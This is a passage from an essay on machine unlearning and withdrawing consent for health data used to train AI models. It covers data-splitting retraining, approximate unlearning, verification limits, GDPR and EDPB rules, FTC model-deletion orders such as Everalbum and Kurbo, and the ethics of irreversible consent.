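The last row is the number of people who had confirmed their withdrawal from UK Biobank by 22 May, after the attempt to sell its data. Handled together, their withdrawals would have affected practically every part, so splitting the data would have saved no computation. The developer could retrain one part for each withdrawal as it arrives, but 158 of these retrainings would take as much computation as about eight full runs. Handling withdrawals in batches takes less computation, but leaves the records of the first people to withdraw in the model for longer.

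Splitting the data into more parts would reduce retraining but harm the model. To limit the retraining after 158 withdrawals to 40% of a full retraining, a developer would need about 310 parts. If UK Biobank's 500,000 participants were split that way, each sub-model would learn from about 1,600 people, and a disease that affects one person in 2,000 would appear less than once per part on average.

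Bourtoule and colleagues found the same trade-off. With 20 parts of 50 slices each, their method handled eight deletions from 250,000 shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 deletions from about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

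The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting from a network already trained on public data and adapting it separately to each part of the training data. The method can then remove only the records used in the adaptation, so it doesn't help people whose data trained the original network. Such starting points are common in medicine too. Foresight, for example, was built on Meta's Llama 2.

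Bourtoule and colleagues expected withdrawals to be rare, citing research that put requests at about one per million records. UK Biobank had 158 withdrawals among half a million participants, about 300 times that rate, and 13% of 23andMe's customers asked for deletion after the bankruptcy. People tend to leave at the same time, after bad news, which is when splitting the data into parts helps least. The developer could put the people most likely to leave in the same few parts, but Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make the model less fair, because those people may belong to groups that such models already disadvantage.

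A subtler problem arises if people leave because of the model's output. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee for data split in this way holds when withdrawals don't depend on the model's behaviour. If Ruth leaves after seeing the model's prediction about her, her decision may depend partly on how the developer split the data. Choosing the records for each part independently makes it possible to extend the guarantee to cases like hers.

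Developers have to do all of this before training. Bogen and colleagues note that they can't apply the method afterwards to a model they trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3. If Ruth's developer didn't plan for withdrawals, it can't use this method now.

### Adjusting a finished model

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of an existing model so that it resembles one trained without the record. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a method that estimates in a single step how the weights would differ without the record, adjusts them accordingly, and adds random noise to hide the small remaining trace. The method works well for simple models, but for neural networks it depends on layers trained on public data or with differential privacy.

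The guarantees are probabilistic and rest on mathematical assumptions that real training may not meet. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all such methods were designed for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, and they don't transfer easily to generative models. They are easier to apply to the model Ruth's developer built, which only outputs the probability of each disease on a list.

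Many methods called unlearning in generative AI train the model further to avoid certain outputs, or put a filter between the model and its users, without trying to remove anything. Bogen and colleagues call this output suppression and think it arguably has nothing to do with unlearning. A filter can even require the developer to keep the information so that the filter can recognise what to block.

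### How anyone could check

Training involves chance, and runs on different data can even produce the same weights, so Ruth can't confirm the removal by examining them. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore treat the training procedure as the evidence and assume that the developer is honest about following it. Ruth would be relying on the developer's word, as UK Biobank relied on institutions' confirmations of deletion.

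Outsiders can test the model's behaviour by asking it for the removed information or by running a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. The best comparison is with a model retrained from scratch without the data, but a developer who could afford to retrain could use that model and wouldn't need to remove the data from the original.

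Passing a behavioural test is weak evidence that a model has forgotten something. Bogen and colleagues, who published a shorter version of their paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, cite an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn hazardous biology and then recovered the ability by training it further on unrelated, harmless material. A user can also put the missing information into a prompt, and the model may then reason with it as if it had never forgotten. The biology experiment covered a broad subject, so it doesn't show that one patient's record would come back in the same way. But it matters for reuse chains, where other firms routinely fine-tune a model after its developer has tested it.

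More recent work has tried larger removals. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) tried to delete a whole category of images from a classifier. Removing one category from an ordinary network required retraining the entire model, so the researchers developed a series of versions split into parts. A developer would face a similar task if a hospital withdrew all its patients' records. If those records had been spread across the parts at random, nearly every part would contain some of them, so it would be better to give each hospital its own parts. That would require tracking where each record came from, which aggregators often fail to do.

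### What removal does and doesn't achieve

Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't do most of what lawyers and policymakers hope for, mainly because they confuse removing a record with controlling what a model produces. Applied to Ruth, the difference looks like this:

| What the developer does | Does her record still affect the weights? | Could the model still reveal facts about her? |
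|---|---|---|
| Retrains from scratch, or retrains her part of a split model | No | Yes, by inference from similar people |
| Adjusts the finished weights | Probably very little, if the method's assumptions hold | Yes, by inference |
| Trains the model to avoid an answer, or adds a filter | Yes | Less likely, but still possible |

The image generator CommonCanvas shows how the inference happens. Its makers trained it only on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are people's photographs with the character in them. Similarly, if Ruth's sister also joined the biobank, her answers about illness in the family describe Ruth and stay in the dataset after Ruth has left. Bogen and colleagues raise the same difficulty with photographs, where it isn't clear whether deleting a person's images should include family pictures or pictures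 that show her only in the background.

Removing data from a model may also change its answers to unrelated questions, and nobody can fully predict which ones. Removal does not limit how people use the model's outputs, so an insurer could still raise Ruth's premium using a model that has perfectly unlearned her record.

This critique is less damaging for consent than it sounds. Bogen and colleagues allow that removing the data may be enough if the complaint is only that somebody used a person's data without consent. It may not matter that the model can still make inferences about her from data that other people properly agreed to share. Ruth's withdrawal takes back her own contribution, and she was never entitled to stop a model from learning about people like her. But she can't expect removal to keep her health private as well.

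Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technical methods will improve much soon, and advise judges and regulators to ask whether a company took reasonable steps. Their forecast could be wrong, but better algorithms wouldn't resolve the confusion between removal and control. That test also seems right for withdrawal, provided regulators consider what the developer did before training. A company that never kept track of which record came from whom will later find removal unreasonably difficult.

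### What European regulators can order

Bogen and colleagues write that lawyers still debate whether the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models, although technical papers commonly assume that it does. They think that requiring the deletion of an entire model because one person asked would be an extreme reading of the law, since the model also contains what it learned from thousands of other people.

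The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish data protection authority requested, addresses the related problem of AI models that companies developed by unlawfully processing personal data. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024), a regulator may impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order the company to erase particular people's data or part of the dataset. It may also order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, but must consider whether that is proportionate and whether retraining would be enough. The law firm CMS, in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists retraining among the orders a regulator could make.

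The legal position of a company that deploys another developer's model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the company should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law, according to The Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*. If the model was truly anonymised before deployment, the GDPR may not apply to its later use, and the developer's original violation doesn't make that use unlawful.

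This second rule gives developers a good reason to make models that don't memorise people's records. It also means that a company could train on Ruth's record unlawfully and its customers would be free to use the model, as long as nobody could get her data out of it. The rule fits a law about personal data but is poorly suited to consent, because Ruth's complaint about the training doesn't depend on whether the model memorised her record.

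The Opinion covers data that a company never had the right to process. A developer that trained with valid consent is in a different position, because under the GDPR a withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. After the withdrawal, the developer must stop processing the data on the basis of that consent, but whether it must also change the model depends on the debate about erasure. Velli (2024) notes that people can request erasure of unlawfully processed data, and that regulators can order it without a request, but that erasure may be technically complex for AI models.

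### Orders to delete models in the United States

The FTC has gone further than European regulators by ordering companies to destroy models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the Cambridge Analytica case, in which the agency required the deletion of any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from illegally collected Facebook data.

In January 2021 the FTC applied the idea to the photo app Ever. According to the FTC, the app's owner, Everalbum, turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs and the models it had developed from users' pictures. Mintz reports that the company, by then called Paravision, had 90 days to destroy the models and confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so.

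In 2022, the FTC settled with Weight Watchers and Kurbo, its weight-loss app marketed to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app collected children's information without parental permission. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained algorithms on the data. The law firm saw this as a sign that model deletion might become a standard term in settlements.

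The FTC now seems to keep model deletion available as a remedy without choosing it. On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options were still available, according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). They also report that the FTC required no deletion in its settlements with OkCupid or with Disney, which paid $10 million over children's privacy. The agency does still order companies to delete data. In June 2026 it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed information about more than 10.1 million students, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026).

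This matters more because the FTC has few ways to make companies pay. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's ruling that the FTC Act doesn't authorise the agency to obtain monetary remedies such as restitution. If the FTC neither fines a company for a privacy violation nor takes away the model, as happened with OkCupid, the company can keep what it gained.

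In the OkCupid case, though, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the users' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), some Democrats had criticised the settlement for not going far enough, and Clarifai also gave an account of the deletion to a member of Congress. Political pressure may therefore have led to the deletion, which the settlement didn't require. But after nearly twelve years, the models were probably worth little, and deleting them can't undo whatever customers had done with them.

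Deletion orders also share the weakness of deletion requests, because they bind only the company that signed the settlement. If Ruth's developer destroyed its model, the firms that had already fine-tuned their own copies would still have them. If it had posted the weights online, nobody would know who had copies.

### Whether withdrawal has to undo anything

If a patient withdraws consent halfway through an operation, the surgeon has to stop as soon as it is safe. The surgeon didn't wrong her by doing the first half and needn't reverse it. Similarly, nobody expects scientists to retract a paper because one participant has withdrawn from the study. So if Ruth's consent covered the training, that training is still permissible after she withdraws, but any new training on her record is not.

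A model that is still running is harder to classify. Pistilli and Trevelin write that a person's "digital trace" stays in the weights after withdrawal and continues to influence the model's output. On their view, the use has never really stopped. But lasting influence isn't always continued use. A doctor can apply what she learned from treating a patient even after that patient moves to another practice. The patient has no claim on the doctor's experience, though the doctor must still keep the patient's secrets.

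The doctor comparison suggests dividing models by what they retain. If someone can get Ruth's details out of a model, whoever holds the model still holds information about her, and her withdrawal gives them a reason to remove that information. If the model contains only general patterns, such as how blood pressure relates to heart failure, keeping it seems much more like keeping the doctor's experience. The memorisation tests therefore matter morally as well as legally, and the developer is responsible for running them.

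One objection is that withdrawals add up. Ruth's record makes almost no difference to the model, so her withdrawal alone seems too small a reason to change it. But if half the volunteers withdrew because an insurer had started using the model, it would depend heavily on data from people who object to it, even though each of them had as weak a claim as Ruth. The developer could reasonably retrain the model once without any of their records. That might not give them what they want, though, because the insurer could use the new model on them just as easily. A limit on how anyone may use the model would serve them better, since they object to its use in insurance.

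Developers also replace their models regularly, which makes a modest rule possible. Training a new version on the old dataset is a new use, so it should leave out everyone who has withdrawn by then. A company that retrains every month could do this at almost no extra cost, and the influence of Ruth's data would disappear within weeks. The rule wouldn't cover firms that fine-tune the old weights without using the dataset again.

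All this assumes that Ruth consented to the training, but for a model of many diseases, she didn't consent to most of it. She can't withdraw consent she never gave, so the question for that part is how the developer should repair a wrong. The case for undoing the training is then stronger, because a company shouldn't keep the benefit of using something it had no right to use. Retraining without her record would usually be enough, since destroying the model would also waste what willing volunteers had contributed. If nobody in the file had agreed to a general risk model, an order to destroy the model, like Everalbum's, would fit better.

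### Consent that can't be undone

A biobank might tell volunteers beforehand that they can't withdraw their data from a trained model. Pistilli and Trevelin count reversibility among the assumptions of traditional consent, alongside specificity and foreseeability. If valid consent always had to be reversible, the biobank would in effect be admitting that the consent was defective.

People often validly agree to irreversible things, though permanence makes it more important that they know what they are agreeing to. A living kidney donor, for example, can refuse up to the moment of the operation but can't ask for the kidney back afterward.

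The kidney donor also knows roughly what will happen to the kidney. A volunteer who lets a developer train a general-purpose model on their data permanently gives up control over uses that nobody has thought of yet. The concern about researchers' arbitrary control, which helps justify the right to withdraw, is greatest when the purpose is open and the use is permanent, and much weaker when the developer commits to a narrow purpose. A person could reasonably agree to the permanent use of their record in a model that helps doctors predict heart failure, but permanent consent to "any lawful purpose" would leave them with almost no say at any stage.

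A useful warning would explain what leaving can and can't do. Ruth's form could have said: "If you leave, we will delete your record and keep it out of any model we train afterwards. We can't remove it from models we have already trained, and we may not be able to recall copies that others hold." The biobank should then check that people have understood this, since hardly anyone has tested whether volunteers know the limits of leaving. It should also let them join without agreeing to AI training. Otherwise, people who want to help heart research have to accept a permanent use of their data in order to take part.

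Warning people that their data may be impossible to remove doesn't excuse every limit on removal, because some limits result from the developer's own choices. If a developer could have split its data, tracked each record and kept its weights, but skipped these steps to save money, it shouldn't describe removal as impossible. It should say that it decided not to make removal possible, and volunteers might respond differently to that. In the European Union, a warning also can't take away the right to withdraw consent. An organisation relying on consent can at most tell people accurately what will happen if they withdraw.

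The biobank would have had to warn Ruth before she signed, because none of the later holders could speak to her. Instead, she heard that she could leave whenever she liked. Even a candid notice on the developer's website now would reach her after the training, too late for her to decide about it.
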